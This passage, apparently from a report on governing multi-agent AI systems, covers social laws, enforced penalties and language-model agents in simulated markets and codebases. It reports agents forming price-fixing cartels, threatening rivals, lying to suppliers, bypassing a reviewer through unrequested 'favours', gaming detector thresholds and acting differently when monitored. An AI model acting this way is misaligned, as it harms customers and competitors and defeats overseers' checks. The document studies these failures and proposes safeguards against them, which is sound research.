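Without a law, either agent can guarantee itself at most −2, by defecting. A law that makes both cooperate raises this guarantee to 1, so Shoham and Tennenholtz call it rational to accept the law. But if agent 2 obeys, agent 1 can get 3 by breaking the law. Their argument assumes that a central authority guarantees compliance after everyone has accepted.

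Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asked which laws could do without that guarantee. A law is *stable* if it meets three conditions, each of which assumes that the other agent obeys:

- Each agent can be sure of at least an agreed minimum payoff.
- No forbidden action would guarantee an agent more than the law does.
- All of an agent's permitted actions guarantee it the same payoff, so it has no reason to ignore some of them.

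An action's guaranteed payoff is its payoff in the worst case. Judging actions this way suits an agent that has promised a client a certain number of finished tasks and can't risk falling short. In the table above, the only stable law makes both agents defect, so it is useless.

Tennenholtz also found that a loose law can be stable where a precise one isn't. Suppose two agents each have a server and one job a day, which they can run in the morning or the afternoon. Either could cheat by also borrowing the other's server for a second job. If the server is idle, the cheat gains and the owner gets the bill. If it is in use, both agents' work crashes. The payoffs are invented:

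| | Agent 2 works in the morning | Agent 2 works in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 obeys** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 borrows in the morning** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Agent 1 borrows in the afternoon** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the law makes agent 2 work every morning, agent 1 can safely borrow its server every afternoon and get a payoff of 2. If the law instead requires each agent to use its own server but lets it choose when, agent 1 doesn't know when agent 2's server will be idle. Obeying guarantees 1, while borrowing could bring −1, so the law is stable if agent 1 guards against the worst case. The law is less secure if agent 1 maximizes its average payoff, because it would then borrow whenever it could guess agent 2's hours more than two-thirds of the time, and agent 2 would have to keep varying them to prevent this.

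Tennenholtz proves that some games have no stable law, and that finding one is NP-complete in general, though it becomes easy when one agent has far fewer options than the other.

### Rules that survive some disobedience

Ågotnes and colleagues describe four people at a conference who share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. The same problem arises for software agents:

| Agent | Needs at the same time |
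|---|---|
| a | Printer and PC |
| b | Printer and scanner |
| c | Scanner and PC |
| d | Scanner |

The agents take turns acting. Under the rule, an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The aim is for every agent to get what it needs again and again.

If a breaks the rule, it can keep the only printer forever, and b never finishes. If b breaks it, a never finishes. The rule therefore depends on both of them. It can survive disobedience by c or d, because there are two scanners, but if both disobey they can keep both scanners and b gets none. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest writing such conditions as a logical formula, which in this case is:

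a ∧ b ∧ (c ∨ d)

In words, a and b must obey, and so must at least one of c and d.

A cruder measure, *k-robustness*, is the number of agents that can disobey before a rule stops working. It is useful when nobody knows in advance which agents will misbehave. The conference rule can't tolerate even one unknown offender, because the offender might be a or b. Buying a second printer would let the others keep taking turns if any one agent hoarded equipment, and it may be easier than policing four agents.

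Checking whether a given group's obedience is enough to achieve an aim can be computationally hard. The check is easy if the aim must hold however events unfold, as most safety rules require, because obedience by more agents then can't do any harm.

### Imposed rules and learned norms

Research on norms covers both how agents acquire rules and what makes them keep them. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, thought that artificial agents might need norms to work with people, since norms are central to how people deal with one another. The later work reviewed in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) separates *regimentation*, which makes a forbidden act impossible, from *enforcement*, which leaves the act possible but monitors and punishes it. Researchers in the 2000s built both into *electronic institutions*,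 software that stands between agents, checks their actions against the rules and applies sanctions.

Agents can also arrive at norms without a designer. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, agents meet at random, remember how many points each of their actions has earned, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers keep right and 40 keep left, and each driver in a meeting gets 1 point if the two match and −1 if they don't. Drivers who keep right average about 0.2 points per meeting, and those who keep left average about −0.2. Drivers who keep left soon have a negative total and try the right, which lowers the average for those still keeping left. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that agents following this procedure eventually settle on an acceptable convention in a class of games.

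A designer may want agents to learn norms because the makeup of the population may be unknown or may change, and because working out every rule beforehand may take too much computing. People often learn software standards in the same way, and these standards spread long before any official body adopts them.

There are also good reasons to prefer imposed rules. The convention that wins may depend on which one happened to start with more followers. A newcomer that learned its habits elsewhere will clash with the group, like the simulated drivers that pulled to opposite sides for an ambulance. A group can also settle on a norm that benefits its members but harms everyone else, such as keeping prices high. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents came to violate protocols through repeated interaction, without being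 told to.

Supporters of learned norms can answer that imposed rules have similar faults, since they go out of date and agents may learn to stay just inside a fixed threshold while defeating its purpose. But an operator can read a written rule, test it and replace it the same day, which can't be done with a habit that agents have picked up from one another. It seems reasonable to let agents develop their own conventions where any shared answer will do, such as naming branches in a codebase, and to impose rules where outsiders could be hurt.

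### Rules with an "or else"

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' work, which appears in a companion paper with the same main title. It uses a grammar that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom developed for human institutions. A full rule states whom it applies to, whether an action is required, permitted or forbidden, what the action is, when the rule applies, and what happens if someone breaks it (the "or else"). An instruction in an agent's prompt usually lacks the last part. Human institutions can manage without it to some extent, because people also feel guilt and worry about their reputations. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents of these feelings, so the researchers would rely on formal consequences alone.

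As with the payment in a binding contract, the penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that gain is 3 − 1 = 2 against an agent that cooperates. If the offender might escape detection, the condition is:

p × S ≥ g

Here p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and g is the gain. If one violation in four leads to a penalty, the penalty for a gain of 2 has to be at least 8.

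Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't exchange messages. In earlier research, firms in such a market had divided it between them, with each concentrating on one product. The researchers compared three conditions:

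- *No rules*: the firms simply tried to maximise profit.
- *Written rules*: each firm's prompt contained a fixed text that banned collusion and dividing the market.
- *Enforced rules*: an ordinary program watched the firms' public output for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program could then warn a firm, fine it or suspend it from the market.

Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a set number of rounds. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour. Each round, both firms received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

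Each condition had 90 runs, spread across GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three possible pairings of these models. The researchers graded collusion by how far the firms specialised and dominated products, compared with what independent competitors would do.

| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
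| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the average collusion grade for every model and pairing. The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it.

The threat of punishment alone was not enough to make firms keep the rules. Firms received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 enforced runs, with an average of nearly five fines per run. The system suspended firms only 12 times, because it turned down 244 suspension requests in which the suspicious behaviour hadn't lasted long enough.

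The large effect has several possible explanations. Enforcement added fresh advice every round as well as fines, and no condition tested the advice alone. The researchers tried several versions of the enforcement scheme before choosing one, but used a single text for the written ban. The detector also tracked specialisation and market dominance, which the researchers used to grade collusion, so firms could have improved their grade by avoiding the detector's triggers. The lower profits suggest that more than the grade changed, but fines account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and have yet to test markets with three or more firms or with firms that can talk.

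### Agents that break rules to help each other

Firms in the market profited by colluding, but Choudhury and colleagues studied agents that broke a rule with nothing to gain. Two agents worked on separate tasks in one codebase, and each owned some of the files. The platform stopped an agent from editing the other's files and told it to send such changes to a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer became unavailable. For the remaining ten tasks, one agent needed changes to its partner's files, while the partner needed changes only to its own.

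The owner could still edit its own files, so it could make the change for the blocked agent without any review. Choudhury and colleagues call this a *favour*. Nobody told the agents to help each other, and they shared no reward. The roles were fixed within a run, so the owner couldn't expect a favour in return.

Across four models, 58.8% of runs in small test codebases included at least one favour, compared with 95% of runs on feature requests from real open-source projects. The setting mattered as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, did favours on about 29% of tasks in the test codebases and 89% in the real ones.

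Some tasks were designed so that the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. Favours on these tasks harmed the absent team 43.7% of the time, although a safe alternative always existed. Claude usually found it and caused harm in fewer than 2% of cases. The other models caused harm in 25% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the warm-up tasks.

The researchers then tried different rules with GPT-6 Luna, running each version 20 times:

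| Version | Tasks with a direct request to the owner | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 42.5% | 86% |
| "Send requests only to the reviewer" | 0% | 61% |
| "Do only your own task" | 25.5% | 0% |
| Both rules | 0% | 0% |
| Standard instructions, no shared channel | 38% | 20% |

Agents followed the rule about where to send requests. They stopped asking owners for changes and asked only the absent reviewer. But they posted these requests in a shared channel, where the owners read them and made the changes unasked. Every remaining favour was voluntary, so an auditor who looked only for improper requests would have reported full compliance, even though the share of favours that did harm stayed at about 44%.

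The rule that each agent do only its own task stopped agents from doing favours for each other, because it applied to the agent able to make the change. It also left the blocked agents unable to finish any of their tasks while the reviewer was away. In the terminology of social laws, the rule was not useful, because it didn't leave every agent a way to do its job. An organisation that adopts it needs a second reviewer, or work will go unfinished when the first is away.

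Removing the shared channel ended voluntary favours but not requested ones. It would also stop agents from warning one another about real problems.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried to make favours safer without banning them. On trap tasks, a penalty for harming the absent team cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and favours became slightly less common. Telling agents which earlier edit had broken something cut that share to 20.7%, but favours rose from 77.5% to 87% of tasks. The feedback prevented harm at least as well as the penalty, but it made agents more willing to bypass the reviewer, which an operator that wants every change reviewed would count as a failure.

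Agents helped less when they had fewer turns. Favours fell from 86% to 43% of tasks when owners had 8 turns per task instead of 15, and to zero when they had 4. With 4 turns and an instruction to help where possible, the rate rose to 87%, so the owners had been able to help even with 4 turns.

A written rule stopped favours completely but barely reduced collusion. The models and tasks differed, but so did the incentives. Colluding raised a firm's profit, whereas the owner of a file lost nothing by leaving it alone. Pierucci and colleagues may be right that instructions fail under pressure, but agents don't always face pressure to break a rule.

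### Sharing scarce resources

Researchers have also tested whether agents restrain themselves when they share a resource that overuse would destroy. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, language-model agents fished a lake whose stock regrew between rounds, and most models overfished until the stock collapsed. Those models are now several generations old, but in Anthropic's 2026 experiment, much stronger models with no rule about sharing a job queue still flooded it.

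Honest agents can also waste a scarce resource because they lack rules for talking to one another. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to arrange meetings between a professor and several students or teaching assistants whose calendars left few free slots. Some runs used only GPT-5.4, and others used Claude Opus 4.8 for one agent. When the professor's agent talked to each person separately, it arranged a group meeting with seven assistants in 20% of the GPT-5.4 runs and in none of the mixed runs. Even with one professor and one student, two GPT-5.4 agents could exchange over a hundred messages because they kept thanking each other after booking the meeting.

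A single uncooperative agent could do much more damage. An agent that replied promptly but always had an excuse often got the meeting postponed beyond the requested week. It broke no rule, because nobody had stated how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. In another test, one agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. The lie worked in every run with GPT-5.4 and in 20% to 30% of the mixed runs, but the researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4.

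Chugh and colleagues propose a *social harness*, software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers:

1. *Identity*: each agent signs its messages, so that others can verify who sent them and on whose behalf.
2. *Communication*: messages reach everyone reliably and in the same order, and the group can settle who speaks next before anyone writes a reply.
3. *Personal firewall*: each agent screens messages for false authority, threats and other manipulation.
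4. *Shared norms*: the group agrees rules for the task, such as how many people must accept a time and when to stop talking.
5. *Institutions*: signed records let investigators establish what happened, and offenders can lose access.

The first two layers prevent some failures, the next two help agents notice bad messages, and the last deals with harm afterwards. Chugh and colleagues have not shown that this design would prevent the failures in their experiments. It does connect penalties to identity, and without that link an offender can return under another name.

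### Penalties for agents that can be copied

A fine on a software agent takes money from its principal. It influences the agent only if the agent knows about the fine and has been told to care about money. Both were true in the market experiment, where the firms' job was to maximise profit and they received a notice of their status each round. An agent told to finish a rewrite by Friday might treat a fine as irrelevant.

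Restarting an agent can also erase its memory of a penalty. A copy with no record of its predecessor's two warnings may commit the same offence again, so the platform has to keep that record and give it to each new copy.

New identities are a bigger problem. If a suspended agent's operator can open another account, the suspension costs only as much as the new account does. Let c be the cost of replacing an identity. The condition for deterrence then becomes:

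p × (the smaller of S and c) ≥ g

Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent €2, the platform catches one violation in four, and the fine is €8. The expected fine is €2, just enough to cancel the gain. If the operator can avoid the fine by abandoning the account and opening another for €1, the expected loss falls to 25 cents, however large the fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' review lists this ease of changing identities among the open problems in preventing collusion.

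A platform can raise c by requiring a deposit that an agent loses if it disappears without paying a fine. In this example, the deposit would have to be at least €7, because a new account already costs €1. Deposits favour rich principals, though, and the amount needed grows quickly as violations become harder to detect. The platform could also tie every agent to a verified principal and apply the penalty to all of that principal's agents. Copies with the same model and instructions are likely to behave alike, so one copy's offence is evidence about the rest, although penalising them all may seem unfair to those that did nothing wrong.

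A penalty could outlast a restart if developers used it in training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest collecting the warnings, fines and recoveries from a system like theirs and training models on them. This would change the model itself and therefore every future copy. But a model trained to avoid fines might learn to avoid detection rather than obey the rules.

*Reputation* replaces a central penalty with separate decisions by many agents, which record how others behave, share what they know and refuse to deal with offenders. This could work in an open setting where nobody has the power to fine anyone. Like a fine, it needs lasting identities, or an agent with a bad record will start again with a clean one. If others distrust every newcomer to prevent this, honest newcomers suffer too. An agent can also keep its good reputation after its operator has replaced the model behind it.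 Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 behaved very differently in Anthropic's coding conflict, so one model's record would be a poor guide to the other's behavior. A reputation should therefore list the model version and count for less when the version changes.

| Method | Works best when | Main weakness | After a restart or copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Breaking the rule brings no gain | Agents may ignore it under pressure | Still applies if the new copy receives it |
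| Technical blocking | The platform can recognise the forbidden action in advance | Agents may get the same result by permitted means | Still applies if every copy passes through the same checks |
| Penalties | Violations are easy to detect and the offender has something to lose | Agents may learn to avoid detection | Fails unless it reaches the principal or a deposit |
| Reputation | Agents meet repeatedly and records are honest | Newcomers have no record | Lost with a new identity, misleading with a new model |

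Technical blocking is the safest choice for actions that nobody can undo, because a fine won't bring back a deleted database. But in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, the platform blocked agents from editing each other's files, and the changes went through anyway because the owners made them. To prevent this, the platform would have to check both who owns the file and whether the edit belongs to the owner's current task. Choudhury and colleagues describe such a check and a looser one that allows outside help if tests show it is safe. They tried the stricter rule only as an instruction and didn't try the looser one.

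Frequent rule-breaking can also mean that a rule is bad. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that monitors behaviour and assesses the kind of disobedience before deciding how to respond. The system penalises some offenders but also records their disobedience as a reason to consider changing the rule. It penalises trolls too, but gives them no influence on reform. It would be sensible to record favours done while a reviewer is away, since they show that owners are bypassing review and that the organisation needs another reviewer. The two kinds of offender are hard to tell apart, because an agent that wants a rule gone has an incentive to present its violations as principled.

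## Keeping cooperation from turning into collusion

Agents can keep every rule, avoid every clash and still do harm if they cooperate at someone else's expense. The losers may be customers, competitors or the overseers who check the agents' work. The tools that prevent conflict also make this kind of cooperation easier:

- *Shared channels* let two coding agents agree who edits which file, but they also let two sellers agree on a minimum price.
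- *Disclosed goals* tell a seller which of its rivals would welcome higher prices.
- *Commitments* can support any bargain. A contract that fines an agent for flooding a job queue could also fine one for selling too cheaply.
- *Predictable conduct* can divide a market. "Edit only files in your own folder" has the same form as "sell only in your own district".

Anderson expects developers to face the same trade-off in training. Teaching agents to work in teams may make them too ready to go along with a group, while teaching them to compete may make them exploitative. Agents from more than one developer have already coordinated without permission during evaluations that were supposed to be independent.

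### A price example

Suppose two agents sell identical goods that cost each of them €10 a unit. Customers always choose the cheaper seller, and at a price of p euros they buy 30 − p units a day. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*. While the price is above €10, either agent can take all the customers by going a cent lower, so competition pushes the price down to about €10. If the agents acted as one seller, they would instead maximise their joint profit:

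(p − 10)(30 − p)

The maximum is at p = 20.

| | Competitive price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €10 | €20 |
| Units sold a day | 20 | 10 |
| Sellers' total profit | €0 | €100 |
| Buyers' gain (what the goods are worth to them, minus what they pay) | €200 | €50 |

Buyers lose €150 a day. Of this, €100 goes to the sellers, because buyers pay €10 extra on each of ten units. Nobody gets the other €50, which is the benefit lost when people who would have paid between €10 and €20 go without.

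Either seller can gain by undercutting the other. An agent that charges €19.99 instead of €20 takes every customer and earns almost €100 that day, up from its €50 share. If the other agent cuts its price to cost the next day and keeps it there, neither earns anything more, and by the third day the first agent is worse off than if it had stayed at €20. But if the other agent takes ten days to notice, the first agent earns almost €1,000, which would have taken 20 days at €20. Fast, reliable price information, which helps shoppers compare sellers, therefore also helps sellers hold a cartel together.

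### Anthropic's pricing experiment

Anthropic set up a market of this kind with three to eight agents, each paying a wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

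The researchers also ran the market without direct communication. The agents then used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

Matching prices suggest collusion only when they are well above cost, since identical sellers in full competition would also match, at a price close to 10. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion without giving the prices, so its results show how readily the agents coordinated but not how much customers would have lost.

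Anthropic connects this behaviour to the similarity of its agents. Sellers that reason alike may reach the same high price without persuading one another. But similarity doesn't always help them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Language-model agents have colluded in auctions too. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes eight-round auctions in which every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on price floors and enforce them, although nobody had prompted the models to collude.

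### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The agents try to make as much money as possible and can email their rivals. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices.

A later model, Opus 4.8, colluded less often but still did so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one case in which the model agreed to coordinate prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. The model also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they went below the agreed price.

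Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started every cartel that formed in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal but later considered passing off a pricing agreement as "market stabilization".

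A game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 shows how fragile such agreements can be. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which every agent paid $1.50 a bottle and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin to win its rivals' customers. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, adds that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it. Management acknowledged every report but never intervened. If it had enforced the agents' agreements without checking their purpose, it would have helped Sol enforce a price-fixing cartel.

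Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 offers a partial explanation of the earlier misconduct. Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The explanation doesn't mention cartels specifically. Anderson writes that the cartels disappeared along with the training, but Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. The explanation also doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which a different company trained.

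Removing the training led Opus 4.8 to send roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and to accept prices about twice as high from suppliers in general.

The newest results are more encouraging. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded in four Arena games, although all three still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so a model can do well without a cartel, at least against rivals that also refuse to join one.

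An agent's reason for refusing to collude may affect whether it refuses elsewhere. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed worried about punishment, so it might collude where it expects nobody to check. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation and sometimes reasoned that no real person would be hurt, so they might collude less in a real market than in the game.

### Earlier pricing algorithms

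Sellers used software to fix prices long before language models could run a shop. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a seller of posters on Amazon who had fixed prices with competitors. The sellers made the agreement themselves and used pricing software only to carry it out.

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that algorithms could learn to collude on their own. Their programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, but they learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, a punishment that makes cheating unprofitable. Both then gradually returned to the higher price.

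Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it was unclear whether it would ever happen in real businesses. A 2024 study of German petrol stations offered evidence that it might. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not after only one had.

Language models start colluding with much less delay because their training data already describes price wars and cartels. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that GPT-4 pricing agents soon reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Anthropic's agents took only three rounds to agree on explicit price floors.

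### Competition law and tacit collusion

Competition law mainly targets agreements between competitors, not high prices themselves. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. *Tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high merely by watching and responding to one another, is generally lawful on its own. It would be hard to forbid because a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices.

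This distinction would probably separate the two versions of Anthropic's experiment. If companies' agents agreed on price floors over a private channel, the messages would look like ordinary evidence of price-fixing. If the agents only matched prices on a public board, investigators might find no agreement, even if customers paid just as much.

Recent measures focus on pricing tools that competitors share. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of using landlords' private data to help them avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may not use rivals' private data when it sets current rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Such rules may still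 not cover sellers whose separate agents only watch one another's public prices.

A company can also be at risk if its agent stays silent when it receives a proposal to collude. In 2016, the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. It held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had colluded, unless they had distanced themselves from the cap. A company should therefore have its agent reject any proposal to fix prices and report it to a person.

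### Which information to share

Competing agents should share the information they need to avoid collisions and withhold what they would need to coordinate prices. Delivery drones need the times and routes of other drones' flights, but not what each customer is paying. A platform can usually let agents share safety warnings, reserved time slots and file locks. It should normally keep planned prices, costs, profit margins and customer lists out of any channel between competitors.

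Some of the information agents need to cooperate can also help them collude. A delivery firm's flight bookings reveal how busy it is and which districts it serves, so rivals could use them to divide up the city. The platform can reduce this risk by showing each agent only the bookings that overlap with its own plans and deleting them after the flight.

Access to prices is harder to restrict because customers need to see them. A platform could let sellers offer discounts that rivals can't see, which would make it harder for a cartel to detect and punish an agent that undercuts it. Shoppers would then have to request several quotes to find the best price. Delaying price information for everyone would also weaken a cartel, but would leave shoppers with out-of-date prices.

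Cutting off all communication between agents is a poor way to prevent collusion. Anthropic's pricing agents still matched prices when they couldn't talk, and its job-queue agents flooded a shared system because they had no way to coordinate. Anthropic suggests a central forum as one possible remedy for failures like the flood. Competing sellers could use the same forum to set a price floor, so its operator should limit the topics and record what the agents write.

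### Whose interests an agreement must respect

An agreement between agents may help both of their principals and still be unacceptable. A sensible test is whether it leaves anyone outside the agreement worse off than if the agents had acted independently. Two delivery companies that take turns using a narrow air corridor can both fly safely, and their customers can still choose between them. If the companies take turns serving neighbourhoods, customers lose that choice.

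The comparison can be difficult because customers might be better off with an agreement that somewhat reduces competition if collisions would otherwise ground both companies' drones. In that case, the platform should check whether a narrower agreement would prevent the collisions equally well. It could forbid agreements about prices, output or the division of customers unless a person approves an exception after hearing from someone who represents the customers.

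Overseers also count as outsiders. Two agents that agree to approve each other's code without reading it both save time, but they defeat the purpose of the review. No agreement should let agents hide information from an auditor or weaken a check on their work.

### How to test for collusion

In a simulation, the tester knows the sellers' costs and how much customers would buy at each price, so it can measure collusion directly:

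collusion level = (p − c) ÷ (m − c)

Here p is the observed price, c is the competitive price and m is the joint-profit price. A result of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers are charging as much as a single seller would. In the example with two agents, a price of €16 gives (16 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.6. A tester can then look for the cause:

1. *Change the channels.* Run the agents with private messages, with only public prices, and with prices hidden from rivals. If prices stay high without messages, banning messages won't be enough.
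2. *Force a price cut.* Make one agent charge less for a few rounds. If the others retaliate and all of them later return to the old price, they are probably enforcing a cartel.
3. *Add an agent that always competes.* Check whether the others threaten it, invite it to collude or report it to the operator.
4. *Change the apparent risk of detection.* An agent that refuses to collude only when its instructions mention monitoring is not safe to leave unmonitored.
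5. *Mix the models.* This helps show whether prices match because the agents are coordinating or because they run on the same model.

Using the results as a training target requires great care. Anderson warns that if collusion still earns high rewards, adding a language model to grade the agents' behaviour may teach them to collude more subtly or hide it from the grader. Measuring what customers pay helps because agents can disguise a message more easily than a high price. Anderson also recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents, ideally one from another family.

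Testing for collusion is less certain in a real market, where the operator rarely knows the competitive price. Prices may rise together because a supplier has raised its prices. The operator can look for prices that stay high after costs fall, or that are repeatedly cut and then return to the same level, but it would still have to rule out innocent explanations.

### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | How it limits collusion | What it costs in coordination |
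|---|---|---|
| No private messages | Makes explicit price floors harder to arrange | Agents have more trouble resolving clashes, and can still match public prices |
| A fixed list of message types | Leaves no room to bargain over prices | Agents can't explain an unexpected problem or propose an unusual solution |
| Recorded messages | Gives auditors evidence | Principals may share less, and agents may learn to use coded language |
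| Private discounts | Makes undercutting harder to detect and punish | Buyers can't compare every offer in one place |
| Different models | Makes identical decisions less likely | Agents may follow clashing conventions |
| Fines and suspensions | Make collusion less profitable | Agents may avoid harmless cooperation that resembles collusion |
| Training against collusion | Makes agents less likely to propose or join cartels | Agents may also refuse legitimate agreements |

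Fines and suspensions greatly reduced collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, where a written ban did little.

The right combination depends on who the agents work for. Coding agents in one company can usually have an open channel, because they have no prices to fix and often need to explain unexpected problems. Their operator should focus on keeping reviewers and monitors independent. Agents for competing sellers need a narrower channel, limited to fixed messages about deliveries and safety, and a person to contact about anything else. That person will sometimes answer too slowly to prevent a clash, so the platform also needs a default rule, such as giving the disputed slot to whoever booked first.

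## Deciding who sets the rules and who answers for harm

A marketplace that bans sellers' agents from discussing prices needs the authority to impose the ban, and someone has to bear the loss if the agents collude anyway. The framework that Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department examines who can act when agents fail, but it leaves liability to lawyers. The row on compensation below therefore relies on ordinary contract and injury law.

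| Power | Singular setting | Federated setting | Open setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | The organisation | The members jointly, or a platform that sets terms of entry | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups for their members |
| Change them | The organisation, at any time | Whoever the agreement names | Each organisation or group, but nobody for everyone |
| Inspect agents | The organisation, though the model's developer may withhold details | Each member inspects its own and sees what others must share | Each organisation inspects its own |
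| Halt agents | The organisation | Each member stops its own, and a platform can cut off access | Each organisation stops its own, and others can refuse to deal with them |
| Compensate losses | The organisation absorbs its own losses and answers to outsiders | Members pay as the agreement provides | Whoever a court can identify and reach |
| What no one can do | List everything a general-purpose agent might do | Undo another member's actions alone | Give every agent an identity, or halt them all |

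### Singular settings

Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, has trialled agents that detect an unplanned network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware. Telstra governs the whole system, so it can rewrite the agents' rules, read their logs and switch them off without another firm's consent.

An organisation can have this authority and still be unable to use it. If a supervising agent has started other agents, stopping the supervisor may leave the others running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown also stop every agent the supervisor started, and that each agent stop after a set time. Agents can also get around limits on their permissions. An agent that is not allowed to delete records can ask one that is, which will often comply because language models tend to treat incoming requests as legitimate. The remedy is to check the principal's authority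 before every sensitive action, not just at the start of a task.

Human reviewers can also fall behind. If agents make 600 requests for approval a day and a careful reviewer can handle 120, the organisation must either employ five reviewers or reduce the number of requests. It can approve low-risk, reversible actions automatically and slow the agents down when the queue grows. Reid and colleagues also suggest slipping known mistakes into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

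Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities before launch, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent. An organisation could instead approve the agent's plans one by one, or give it more freedom as its record improves, as it would with an apprentice. Unlike an apprentice, the agent can't be held to account for its mistakes, so a named person has to answer for them.

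### Federated settings

Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, use coding agents to write much of its code. A shared licence and a contribution agreement govern their work, and the project's maintainers review it. The maintainers can change the contribution rules, reject code and block accounts, but they can't switch off a contributor's agent, which runs on the contributor's own machine. A user harmed by faulty code may have nobody to claim compensation from, because open-source licences usually disclaim liability.

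Firms that trade with one another need to settle more in advance. Reid and colleagues separate the agreement that binds the organisations from the infrastructure their agents use. The agreement can define words such as "delivery", name an arbitrator, state what counts as evidence and set a period for cancelling large deals. The infrastructure can verify identities, reject malformed messages and pause trading when the agents' combined behaviour crosses a threshold. Reid and colleagues would keep some thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them. Secrecy makes it harder for a firm to check whether a pause was fair, so an auditor should be able to see the thresholds.

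Some rules work only if they are compulsory. A firm whose agents take less water from a shared reservoir loses out to firms whose agents take more. Firms also have little reason to look for collusion by their own agents, because they profit from it. An agreement can solve both problems by requiring firms to accept quotas and monitoring as conditions of entry.

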